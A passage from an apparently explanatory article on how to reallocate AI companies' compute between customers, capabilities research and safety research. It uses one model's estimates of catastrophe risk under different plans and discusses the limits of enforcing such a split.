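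Gan also asks whether the extra compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. It should come from customers if they could use the chips that capabilities research no longer needs after the 18 months, because any delay would then hurt them a lot. But if capabilities research already uses more than 64% of total compute, the extra should come from there instead. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. If all of that were capabilities research, it would be above the threshold, but the 73% includes serving free users, so the true research share may be below 64%.

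Either way, somebody would have to enforce the division. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, its researchers moved most of the chips this freed to experiments on other models. A rule that only slowed capabilities research might do little for safety research.

The model calculates the lowest risk achievable for a given loss of service, but not how much safety research is enough. In the main case, the best plan still leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe, which hardly anyone would accept. The risk would fall to 21% if customers gave up 69% of their service and capabilities research slowed by up to three months. A regulator who wanted it below 1% would need better methods, a much longer delay or a good reason to think the danger was smaller to begin with.

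Some harm would also occur even with more research. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases the research was sufficient, but the companies hadn't applied it.
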